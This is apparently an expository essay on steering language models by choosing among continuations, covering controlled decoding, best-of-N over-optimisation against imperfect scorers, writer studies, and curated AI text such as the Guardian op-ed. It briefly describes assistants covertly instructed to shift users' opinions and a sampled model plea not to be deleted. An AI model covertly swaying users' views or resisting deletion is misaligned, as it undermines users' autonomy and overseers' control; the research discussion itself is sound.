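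*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses such a predictor to automate the loop that a Loom user performs by hand. Its method, blockwise best-of-K, generates K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats from there until the text ends.

The predictor was trained in two ways. The first labeled every partial text with the score its finished version received. The second used the fact that a partial text's value equals the average value of all the texts one token longer, weighted by the model's probabilities. This lets the predictor learn from its own estimates one token ahead, without waiting for a finished text.

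The first test rewarded replies only for length, which can be measured exactly. Blockwise selection with K = 6 produced replies about as long as those chosen as the best of 50 complete replies, with a similar shift in the model's probabilities. The limits calculated earlier make this plausible. One choice among 50 can shift the probabilities by up to 2.9 nats, and one choice among six by up to 0.96, so three choices among six can shift them about as far as one among 50.

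Blockwise selection did less well when the goal was harder to judge. Mudgal and colleagues tried using it to make replies more helpful and less harmful, and to improve summaries of Reddit posts. It improved on the base model in both tasks, but choosing among complete texts with the original scorer worked better. On test pairs of replies, the predictors matched human preferences 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the original scorer. Among block sizes of up to 32 tokens, smaller blocks generally gave worse results.

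A later comparison was more favourable to short blocks. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared programs that had to satisfy several goals at once, using their worst-case score. Choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens beat choosing the best of 16 complete 256-token replies. But the programs were designed to raise this kind of score, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the replies.

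### Keeping several branches alive

Blockwise selection keeps a single branch, so one wrong choice can ruin the text. Sequential Monte Carlo steering keeps several branches. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) shows why this helps, using an example in which the model must continue "The Fed says" without any word longer than five letters.

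A simple program removes every token that would immediately break the rule. With this program, Meta's LLaMA model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". At five letters, "mortg" follows the rule, but the rule allows no natural way to finish the word. With sequential Monte Carlo, the model instead wrote that the Fed "will buy $100B in debt per month", followed by a question about whether this was the top of a wave.

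The program works as follows.

1. Start several copies of the opening.
2. Extend each copy by a token, using only tokens that the rule allows.
3. Multiply each copy's weight by the share of the model's probability that went to allowed tokens. If the model wanted to break the rule, the weight falls sharply.
4. Duplicate copies with high weights and drop those with low weights, keeping the total number about the same.
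5. Repeat until all the texts are finished.

Suppose two copies have equal weights, and the allowed tokens have 90 percent of the probability in one and 5 percent in the other. If the program divides four places in proportion to the new weights, the first copy gets 3.8 on average and the second gets 0.2. The branch that reached "mortg" therefore tends to disappear, and copies of a more promising branch replace it.

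This method detects a dead end only after a copy has reached it, so it works only if another copy has taken a better path. It tends to preserve some variety, unlike a search for the single most probable text. When Lew and colleagues searched for the most probable continuation of "The Fed says", they got just "no", because such a search favours short texts.

The same program can search for text that is likely after each of two prompts, which could help a writer who wants a passage to fit both a genre and a narrator's voice. Lew and colleagues present these as demonstrations and don't measure how often the method succeeds.

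### Small errors in a long text

With perfect estimates of value, choosing step by step can take far less computation than choosing among finished texts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference can grow exponentially with the length of the text, but that small errors in the estimates can build up until the result is useless.

In one example, the model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely, and any string without a *c* is acceptable. With a correct guide, the program would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the guide overrates strings that end in *a* by 10 percent, the program chooses *a* 52.4 percent of the time. Nobody would notice this in a string of ten letters, but a string of 10,000 would have about 5,240 *a*'s, nearly five standard deviations above the 5,000 expected with a correct guide.

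In another example, a guide gets all its information one step late. It can't help with the current choice, but it can show that the previous one was a mistake. Human readers are often in this position. The writer in the invented session, for instance, saw what was wrong with the sister only after reading four confessions.

Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the program go back. Their method, VGB, moves randomly through the tree of partial texts. At each step, it either adds a token or short passage or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the estimated values. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, the results don't get worse as the text gets longer. In tests on balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB came closer to the intended distribution of outputs than methods that only move forward. They didn't test it on stories, but their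 results are a good argument for making it easy to return to an earlier branch point.

### Pushing an imperfect score too hard

A program can compare thousands of continuations, but the more it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the scorer badly overrates. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it gives the top score to the one passage in 1,000 that contains a trick, such as a flattering phrase, even though that passage is two standard deviations worse than average.

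| Passages compared | Chance that a trick passage wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | +1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | +2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.1 |

Choosing the best of 1,000 passages is slightly worse than taking one at random, even though the scorer judges 99.9 percent of passages correctly. The rule that the gain is r times a perfect judge's gain can't predict this, because under that rule comparing more passages always helps. The rule assumes that the scorer's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, and neither assumption holds here.

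Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in older OpenAI models. They used *reward models*, programs trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, used these to choose among responses, and checked the choices against the large model.

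As the number of candidates grew, the true score first rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence in nats, and α and β depend on the scorer. The score peaks when d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 candidates, and by 60,000 candidates a third of the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues developed the formula from tests with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its prediction with 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave higher true scores. But the "true" score came from another model of the same kind, so the exact numbers may not apply to human readers.

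Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested the same problem on tasks with known answers. For each question in GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, they sampled 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and used four reward models to choose among them. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with taking a single response.

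| Scorer | Parameters | Taking the top-scoring response | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The weakest scorer made the answers worse than no selection, while the two strongest still helped even with thousands of candidates. The number of candidates at which selection becomes harmful therefore depends on the scorer and the task, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know in advance for a particular prompt.

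Huang and colleagues propose pessimistic selection, in which the program sets a score threshold, ignores every response below it, and draws at random from the rest, favouring higher scores. This keeps one wildly overrated response from deciding the outcome alone. They prove that the method's guaranteed level of performance doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows. In the experiments, it helped most with the weak scorers, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The figures also use the method's best setting for each case, which favours it somewhat.

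Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N, which simply takes the top-scoring of N responses. They argue that the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, judged methods by the wrong measure. People usually judge open-ended writing by comparing two texts, so an average numerical score may have no clear meaning. They prove that if the aim is instead to win as many comparisons as possible, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method. It can still go wrong when N is too large, and they propose a variant that avoids this.

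The win rate also gives writers a reason to stop early. With a perfect judge, the best of ten candidates already beats a random continuation 91 percent of the time, so reading 90 more can add only eight percentage points. A writer hoping for one exceptional sentence may still want to read them, because the win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner is.

More recent work focuses on the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to work out when more candidates keep helping and when they start to hurt. The outcome depends on which candidates score highest, so a scorer that ranks ordinary responses well can still fail if its few highest scores go to bad ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines this directly by comparing the rank of each candidate's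 score with its true quality within a fixed set.

Training the scorer on more comparisons increases the gain from selection, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the highest true gain that selection reached grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40 percent.

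Other methods leave the scorer unchanged and make the choice more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts curiosity-driven exploration, which normally encourages a program to try unfamiliar things, to make the program more cautious about high scores. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random but favors higher scores, so a tiny lead doesn't settle the choice. A common version makes each candidate's chance proportional to e^(βs), where s is its score. With β = 2, candidates scoring 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0 have chances of about 54, 45 and 1 percent.

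Soft selection has produced only modest improvements in at least one other field, robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidate actions at a time. Moderate values of β gave better results than always taking the top score, but no single value was best on both of the study's measures under every kind of error.

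Programs that choose passage by passage have a further weakness because they judge unfinished text. *Whether or Where?* describes PRM-BiasBench, a test in which researchers inserted errors into step-by-step reasoning. Fluent but wrong steps could still receive high scores.

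## What repeated choosing does to the text and to the writer

Each passage that a person keeps while steering a long story changes the text that the model continues. Reading hundreds of continuations may also change what the person thinks and wants, whereas the automatic scorers in these experiments stay the same from one choice to the next.

### Kept passages as clues to the author

The model receives the kept passages as one continuous text, with no sign that anyone chose them from among others. It therefore predicts the next passage roughly as it would if one author had written everything so far, and a witty paragraph makes more wit likely.

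A toy calculation shows how quickly this can work. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an opening came from a skilled author and a 90 percent chance that it came from an ordinary one. The skilled author writes an acceptable passage 60 percent of the time and the ordinary one 20 percent. The skilled author is three times as likely to write an acceptable passage, so by Bayes' rule each one triples the odds that the author is skilled.

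| Passages kept | Odds, skilled to ordinary | Chance of a skilled author | Next continuations that are acceptable | Average draws to get one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 24% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% | 56% | 1.8 |

The last two columns assume that the model's continuations resemble each author's work in proportion to these probabilities. After three kept passages, the writer needs about half as many draws as at the start. The improvement then slows because even the skilled author writes an unacceptable passage 40 percent of the time. The ordinary author writes unacceptable passages twice as often as the skilled author, so keeping an unacceptable passage after three good ones lowers the probability of a skilled author from 75 percent to 60 percent.

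The inference is mistaken, and the writer benefits from the mistake. If an editor asks for ten versions of every passage and prints the best, even the ordinary author will supply at least one acceptable version 89 percent of the time, and the skilled author almost always will. A reader who knew about the editor would therefore learn very little about the author's skill from the printed passages. After three of them, that reader would put the chance that the author is skilled at only about 14 percent. The model has no information about the editor, so its probabilities shift as if the author had got every passage right the first time.

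A real network doesn't keep a list of two authors, so experiments are needed to show how closely its behaviour follows this pattern. Wang and colleagues' work on mathematics gives indirect support. Two opening tokens typical of worked solutions nearly doubled a base model's accuracy, so a small clue about the document can greatly change how well the model performs. But those tokens identify a kind of document, which may be much easier to detect than an author's skill. A more direct test would have a base model continue the same scene after three strong passages and after three weak ones. Readers who couldn't see the earlier passages would then rate the continuations.

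A turn of phrase can also make its own repetition more likely, as the university's name did in the beam-search example from Holtzman and colleagues. Random sampling escapes such loops more easily, but a writer who likes a mannerism and keeps it twice will probably see it more often, and may eventually have to start rejecting continuations that contain it.

When writers choose a continuation, they also keep features that had nothing to do with the choice. Janus observes in *Cyborgism* that every sample has many arbitrary features. The writer in the invented session kept the sentence about the green tick because it contained a clue, but it also has a dry tone and a focus on stationery. Later continuations will tend to share both. After enough rounds, the story may have a settled voice that the writer never deliberately chose.

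### The "Loom of Time"

In *Cyborgism*, Janus describes a much stranger case of a text coming to resemble the person choosing it. Once Janus could see a dozen AI Dungeon continuations side by side, characters kept working out that they were living in generated text. One interrupted a fight scene to explain how a "Loom of Time" wove reality together, and said, "We prune unnecessary branches from the World Tree."

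Janus branched from that story and got another character to ask about the "Loom Space" that the first had mentioned. One of the resulting branches turned into an operating manual for the Loom. It described an interface and the principles its operators should follow, as though generations of weavers had already worked them out.

Janus thinks selection had synchronised the story with their own mind. They were certain that the manual could not have appeared otherwise, and felt that it expressed an idea they had been unable to put into words. Janus hadn't planned for a manual, and had expected only a revelation about something with the same general shape as the problem they were working on.

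A simpler reading is that the model occasionally produced stories about stories, and Janus, who was fascinated by them, kept choosing them. Janus spent hours a day generating branching stories, already stored them in a tree, and badly wanted a better tool for this work. Weaving as an image of fate and a tree that holds the world together are both old ideas in mythology, so a model trained on fantasy fiction can produce them without special prompting. Janus also steered a character into asking about the Loom, and a manual is a natural answer to that question.

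The simpler reading can also explain the timing of the change. Suppose 2 percent of the stories that could follow a text are about their own making. These stories raise the theme in half of their passages, while other stories raise it in 2 percent of theirs. Suppose also that the reader keeps the theme whenever it appears.

| Passages on the theme already kept | Chance that one continuation raises it | Chance that at least one of twelve does |
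|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 91% |
| 2 | 47% | Over 99% |

A reader who sees one continuation at a time will usually wait a long while for the theme to appear, but one who sees twelve will probably find it within a few rounds. After that, at least one of the twelve will nearly always contain it, so the model would seem to this reader to have changed suddenly. The only thing the calculation assumes about the reader is that they like one theme.

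The two readings overlap, since a fascination is part of a person's mind, but they differ in how much detail passed from Janus to the text. Choosing one of twelve continuations supplies at most 3.6 bits, so a hundred choices supply at most about 360. At Gwern's rate of half a bit per character, that equals about 140 typed words. This is enough to set a theme, a tone and several particular ideas, but most of a long manual would still have to come from the model. This fits Janus's own description of being able to control any feature of the text, but only so many at once, and of getting out far more than they seemed to put in.

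### A record that could separate the two readings

Someone would need the whole tree to decide between the two readings, including the discarded continuations, the order of the choices and every word the reader typed. They would first check when the theme became common among the continuations offered. If the simpler reading is right, the theme should stay rare until the reader keeps a passage that mentions it, then quickly become more common. If it became common earlier, while the reader was choosing between passages about other things, those choices must have carried some information about it.

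In a stronger test, several people would each write down the ideas on their minds and seal the notes before the story began. They would then steer the same model from the same opening, without typing anything themselves. Some would follow their own interests, while others would favour stories about stories. A program choosing at random would produce texts for comparison. Judges who didn't know who had steered which text would try to match the texts to the notes.

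If Janus's reading is right, the judges should be able to match a text to one person's notes in some detail. If they could tell only which people had favoured the theme, the simpler reading would be enough to explain the result. Sealed notes also help because a reader can easily find their own idea in a vague and poetic passage after reading it.

The original episode probably can't settle the matter. The web app Janus was using didn't yet save branches automatically, so many of the discarded continuations are likely gone. The remaining evidence is one person's memory of a striking success, and nobody knows how many other themes came up without developing into anything.

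### Showing writers more suggestions

The evidence about the effect on writers is better, because researchers have run controlled experiments. Most participants wrote their own text and took occasional suggestions, whereas someone using Loom may type almost nothing. The main experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are now several generations old.

Experiments with people are necessary because how well a model performs on its own doesn't reliably show how useful it is to a person. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, collected 1,015 records of people working with four models, including the base model davinci, on five tasks such as solving crossword puzzles and inventing metaphors. The model that performed worst on its own sometimes did as well as the others or better when a person used it.

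In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write four short emails each, with zero, one, three or six suggestions on screen at a time. The suggestions were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, fine-tuned on about 236,000 emails from the energy company Enron.

| Suggestions shown | Lists from which people accepted one | Time to choose one | Accepted suggestions that people then changed | Suggested words per email | Time per email |
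|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | 196 s |
| 1 | 10% | 2.4 s | 26% | 14.7 | 188 s |
| 3 | 15% | 4.0 s | 20% | 21.5 | 209 s |
| 6 | 19% | 5.5 s | 18% | 19.7 | 247 s |

People given more suggestions were more likely to find one they could use and less likely to need to change it, but they took longer. The emails averaged about 46 words in every condition, so the suggestions replaced words people would otherwise have typed.

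Acceptance rose more slowly than simple probability would predict. If each suggestion had an independent 10 percent chance of being acceptable, people would have accepted something from 27 percent of the lists of three and 47 percent of the lists of six. One likely reason is that the program used beam search, which tends to produce similar candidates. People also often kept typing without reading the list, and in those cases a longer list couldn't help.

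People chose suggestions near the top of the list more often. With six on screen, they chose the first 5.8 percent of the time and the fifth or sixth only 1.6 percent. The program put the most probable suggestion first, so people may have been responding more to quality than to position. Randomly sampled continuations come in no particular order, so someone using a Loom could check whether they favor the top of the list by counting how often they keep the first one.

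The suggestions also changed people's wording. In the birthday emails, phrases with the word "lovely" were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions. With suggestions, people wrote "hope you are doing well" and "let me know if you have any questions" several times as often, as you might expect from a model trained on office email. Writers who accept text that is merely good enough can lose wording of their own that was no worse, such as "have a lovely day".

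### Choosing and feeling like the author

People who accepted more suggestions in that experiment felt a somewhat weaker sense of authorship over their emails, though most still agreed that they were the authors. How a program presents its text seems to matter as much as the amount of it. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) had 18 people write birthday greetings and holiday stories on their phones in three ways. They typed alone, chose from three phrases of eight to twelve words, or let GPT-2 write a word per second, stopping it to make corrections.

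| | Typing alone | Choosing from a list | Correcting continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt like the author (median, out of 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Satisfied with the text (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Keystrokes per text | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Presses of the backspace key | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Length in characters | 260 | 340 | 338 |

People who corrected continuous text pressed twice as many keys as people who chose from a list, yet they felt less like the author, so effort can't be the main source of that feeling. The ratings may differ because nothing from a list enters the text until the person chooses it, while continuous text is added unless the person objects. This difference is also relevant to automatic modes such as the one in *textile*, where the program picks the branches and the person can only intervene afterwards.

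The study had only 18 people, 14 of them men. Most participants also preferred typing alone to either kind of help, mainly because they found it easier to include personal details that way.

A person can also control a model by telling it what to do. *Choice Over Control* (Dang, Goller and colleagues, 2023) compared instructing with choosing in a study of 129 people, who each wrote five short texts and spent about five minutes on each. The paper calls text that belongs to the story a *diegetic* prompt and a separate instruction to the model a *non-diegetic* one. Janus's half-sentences are diegetic prompts, because they stay in the finished text.

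Versions of the program offered one suggestion or three, with or without a box for instructions, and one version offered none. The program used text-davinci-edit-001, a tuned OpenAI model designed to take a text and an instruction about it. When people asked for help, they accepted a suggestion 74 percent of the time if they saw three and 55 percent if they saw one. Instructions helped mainly when there was only one suggestion, raising acceptance from 45 to 65 percent.

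In their comments afterwards, 75 people said they preferred being offered several suggestions, and 23 preferred one. On writing instructions, 21 were in favour and 24 against. People wrote an instruction for only about one request in five, and these averaged two or three words. They felt instructions gave them more influence over the suggestions. They rated the versions with an instruction box as more distracting than those without, though most people didn't find any version distracting. Several said stopping to write an instruction broke their concentration.

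People also felt more in control when they saw three suggestions. The feeling has some basis, since the best of three usually suits the writer better than a single suggestion. But the experiment didn't measure whether the finished texts were closer to what people had wanted to write at the start. A person who likes one of three ideas may feel in control of a story whose direction came entirely from the model. Five minutes of paid writing is also a poor test of instructions, because writing them well takes practice. Chat assistants have since made such practice common.

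*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how people write with suggestions that appear at the cursor, as they do in many email programs. It combines an account of writers' experiences with a statistical analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. People shifted from searching their memories for ideas to judging and developing the ideas on the screen. Someone who steers a base model entirely by selection works this way from the second sentence on. They get ideas they would never have had, but they may not find out what they would have written themselves.

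### Whether different writers end up with similar texts

If many people choose from the same model's suggestions, their texts may become more alike. Padmakumar and He (2023) tested this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 essays of around 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model davinci and one with the tuned model text-davinci-003.

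Pressing a key brought up five continuations, sampled at a temperature of 0.9. Writers asked for them about nine times per essay and accepted one about 70 percent of the time with either model. The models supplied roughly a third of the characters in the essays.

| | No model | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of essays on the same topic (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
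| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |

The tuned model made the essays measurably more alike, while the base model had no statistically significant effect. The five continuations the tuned model offered were also much more similar to one another, scoring 0.20 on the overlap measure compared with 0.11 for the base model. Its users therefore had less varied options, which fits the general loss of variety after tuning.

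The effects are small. Essays written with the tuned model were about 8 percent more similar to each other than essays written alone. The result also doesn't prove that the base model had no effect. On every measure of phrases and key points that Padmakumar and He report, essays written with the base model fall between those written with the tuned model and those written alone. These measures overlap a lot, so they aren't independent evidence, but they are consistent with a small loss of variety that 300 essays were too few to confirm.

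Padmakumar and He also found that the phrases people typed themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone, and that almost all the extra repetition was in the tuned model's text. This is only partly reassuring for someone using Loom, because if nearly all of the words come from the model, the writer's own variety has to show up in the choices.

Later studies mostly concern tuned models. *Technohybridism* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which people with access to ideas from an AI system wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more. A person deciding whether to use such a tool sees only the gain in creativity. The review also notes that these studies usually cover a single session, so they can't show what happens to someone who writes this way for months.

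*Technohybridism* also reports that Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI suggestions moved the writing of Indian participants towards Western styles. Writers can resist this by choosing among continuations, but that takes more work for some than for others. Suppose that 40 percent of continuations suit a writer with a common style and 5 percent suit a writer with a rare one. If both read five at a time, the first finds at least one suitable continuation in 92 percent of rounds and the second in 23 percent. The second writer has to read far more, type more, or settle for text in somebody else's style. The kept-passage effect should help over time, since each suitable passage the writer keeps makes the next more likely, but the writer first has to find enough of them.

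### Changes of opinion

Suggestions can also affect what people think. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on the tuned model text-davinci-002, which received hidden instructions to argue for one side. Whenever the person paused, the assistant displayed a single suggestion letter by letter.

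People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it was good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. This was only partly because accepting the assistant's text was convenient. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it also appeared among people who took four to six minutes. About 63 percent of the sentences contained nothing from the model.

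A survey after the task found a smaller shift in opinion. Of the people who had written alone, 35 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction. Most people didn't notice the bias, and only 30 percent said the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant disagreed with them, compared with 10 percent when it agreed.

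The two groups shifted in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the assistants' opinions caused the shifts. It is less clear how long the shifts last, since people answered the survey in the same session. The researchers also made the assistants as one-sided as they could, to see how large the effect might be. A base model has no hidden instruction to take a side, though its training data and the opening may still lead it to favour one.

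The experiment showed people one suggestion at a time, so it measured the effect of exposure, not of choosing from a list. Someone who reads twenty continuations will see more of the model's text but also more disagreement within it. In the discussion below *Cyborgism*, one commenter warned that the barrier between a person's thoughts and the generated text can disappear, so that a character's cruel remarks really hurt. Janus agreed that this happens, but found that seeing several continuations at once made it easier to stay detached, because each was plainly one arbitrary possibility among many. Repeating the opinion experiment with one, five and twenty suggestions would be an easy way to test this. If Janus is right, the shift in opinion should shrink as the list grows, provided the continuations disagree with one another.

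Selection may also strengthen a person's existing opinions. In the opinion experiment, people accepted more suggestions when the assistant agreed with them. A person who keeps passages they agree with will get more of them, because the kept text now reads like the work of someone with those views. After fifty rounds, the writer has a fluent essay in favour of what they believed at the start. Because their own choices shaped the essay, it isn't independent support for those beliefs, even though it appears to be.

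### Who is steering

*Cyborgism* holds that when a person works with a base model in this way, the human is "the only one steering". Its argument is that the model predicts each token as if the document already existed, and doesn't make a prediction less accurate to bring about a different ending later. On this view, the model has no preferences about where the text goes, so any consistent direction over hundreds of choices must come from the person. A tuned assistant may have preferences, which would affect every continuation it offers in ways that are hard for the user to see.

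Some of the essay's readers disagreed. One commenter thought the claim contained an important truth but was false unless qualified, since the model's own steps also move the text in particular directions, and characters in the text can appear to pursue goals. Another argued that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the combined system. A third expected that if things went wrong, the person and model together would develop goals that neither had started with. *Cyborgism* itself acknowledges a significant risk that people will build systems in which the human is not the source of the goals, and says that the relevant ideas about agency are still poorly understood.

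Much of the disagreement comes from using "steering" to mean both aiming for an outcome and influencing which outcome occurs. A base model may have no preference about how Margaret's story ends and still largely determine the ending. Suppose 90 percent of the continuations from some point lead to the sister's confession. When every continuation on offer contains the confession, a writer who would slightly prefer something else, but not enough to generate another round, will end up with it.

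| Continuations read | Chance that all of them lead to a confession |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

How much a person steers therefore depends on how many continuations they read and how much they care about the outcome, and it can vary between aspects of the text. For example, if a writer rejects every sentence in the wrong voice but accepts any plausible event, the writer controls the voice and the model largely determines the plot.

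Researchers could measure this by varying the writer or the model while keeping the other fixed. If ten people steered the same opening with the same model and all ended up with a confession, the plot came mainly from the model. The tone came mainly from the writer if one person used five different models and always ended up with a dry comedy about grief. The essay experiment varied only the model, with the same writers working with two models and with none, and it traced the difference in variety to the text the model contributed.

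The opinion experiment raises a harder problem for the claim that the human alone steers. If reading a model's text can change what people believe, it can probably also change what they want from a story, and their later choices will then reflect preferences that the model helped to form. Janus's own history shows both the human's influence and the model's. Janus wanted a tool for branching stories before any character described one, and then built it, but named it after the image of a loom in a story that the model generated.

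## What a curated text shows about the model and its maker

A reader usually sees only the finished text, not the continuations that the person steering the model saw and rejected. This selection makes it harder to judge from the text how good the model is, what it tends to write, and how much credit the person deserves.

### One good story out of an unknown number

A model that writes a good story 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of writing at least one in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time will almost certainly write one. Suppose a reader sees a single good story and initially thinks either model is equally likely to have written it. How much the reader can learn from the story about which model wrote it depends on how many attempts the publisher chose from.

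| Stories generated | Chance of a good one, 2% model | Chance of a good one, 20% model | Reader's probability for the 20% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 91% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% | 87% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 87% | Over 99.9% | 54% |

A reader who doesn't know how many attempts the publisher made can infer little more about the model than one who knows the number was large. If the publisher is equally likely to have made one attempt or 100, the reader's probability for the better model is 57 percent. OpenAI's remark that a good GPT-2 sample took "a few tries" was therefore useful, though vague.

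Curated text is much better evidence that a model can write good stories, given this opening and this chooser, than that it writes them often. A model that writes a good story once in a million attempts has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts is about 8,700 times as likely to do so.

When a writer selects branch by branch, the model can write every word of a story that it would practically never write alone, so the phrase "within reach" needs some care. In the earlier example of a ten-passage text, a writer choosing passage by passage needed about 40 passages in all, while the model running alone would need about a million complete drafts.

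Opinions and personalities raise the same problem. A plea not to be deleted is one way the model could have continued the conversation, and other branches from the same point may contain indifference or a joke. To find out whether the plea is typical, someone would have to sample many continuations from that point and count the pleas, without choosing among the results. They would also have to vary the opening, because a base model that writes 95 pleas out of 100 may just be continuing the kind of story in which machines plead.

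### The Guardian's "robot" op-ed

On 8 September 2020, the Guardian published an opinion piece written with GPT-3, headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) describes how the newspaper made it. Liam Porr, a computer science student, gave GPT-3 an introduction to continue and a brief for a 500-word article on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. He generated eight articles, and Amana Fontanella-Khan, opinion editor at Guardian US, combined the parts she found most thought-provoking.

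A note below the article gave the prompt and the number of outputs, and explained that the editors had picked the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order in places. But The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) pointed out the same day that the newspaper hadn't marked the edits or published the eight originals in full. Charlie Beckett, a media professor who led a project on journalism and AI, told Tobitt it was odd that readers learned about the human role only at the end.

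The editors also claimed in the note that they could have run any one of the essays whole. If so, the eight essays would have been more impressive than the article. A model that writes a publishable essay 69 percent of the time would produce eight out of eight only about 5 percent of the time, so eight publishable essays would suggest a success rate of at least 69 percent. The Next Web suspected instead that the editors had thrown out a lot of incomprehensible text. Anyone could have settled this by reading the originals. Fontanella-Khan thought that publishing all eight would have been too much, which is reasonable for an opinion page, but the page could still have linked to them.

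Splicing also gives an editor more control than choosing a whole essay. Picking one essay out of eight takes 3 bits. If each essay had ten paragraphs and the editors could use any ten of the 80 in any order, they could make about six quintillion different articles, and specifying one would take about 62 bits. A spliced article also differs from a text made on Loom, where the model generates each passage as a continuation of the passages already kept. GPT-3 never received the Guardian's combined article as input, so the editors created the argument's transitions between paragraphs from different essays.

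Fontanella-Khan defended this as normal editing and said the article represented the best GPT-3 could do. TechTalks (2020) objected that no publication asks a writer for eight versions of an article and takes the best parts, and Bailey made the same complaint in *A Robot Didn't Write This Article*. Editors do cut and reorder, so the comparison isn't absurd, but readers know roughly what a human columnist's first draft looks like, and in 2020 hardly any of them knew what GPT-3's unedited output looked like. The headline encouraged them to take the best available result as typical.

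Confusion over who wrote what continued after the news story. In an article for *California* magazine the following year, Smith quoted several lines as the words of "the robotic author", although she knew about the splicing and discussed it at length. Four of those sentences, from the one about Stephen Hawking's warning to "Believe me", match the introduction that people had supplied in the prompt. Porr had also told her that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim". He may have meant only the cuts and the changed order, or that someone had reworded sentences.

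### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an X account that publishes a language model's output. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, chooses what it posts. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin in 2024. That October, cryptocurrency traders promoted a token inspired by its posts, and the tokens allocated to Truth Terminal became worth more than a million dollars, according to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

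Accounts of the model differ. Agnew describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Ayrey fine-tuned using conversations with Claude Opus. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* identifies the base version of Llama 3 as the starting point. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, describes a chatbot operated with Claude 3, perhaps because of the Claude conversations used in training.

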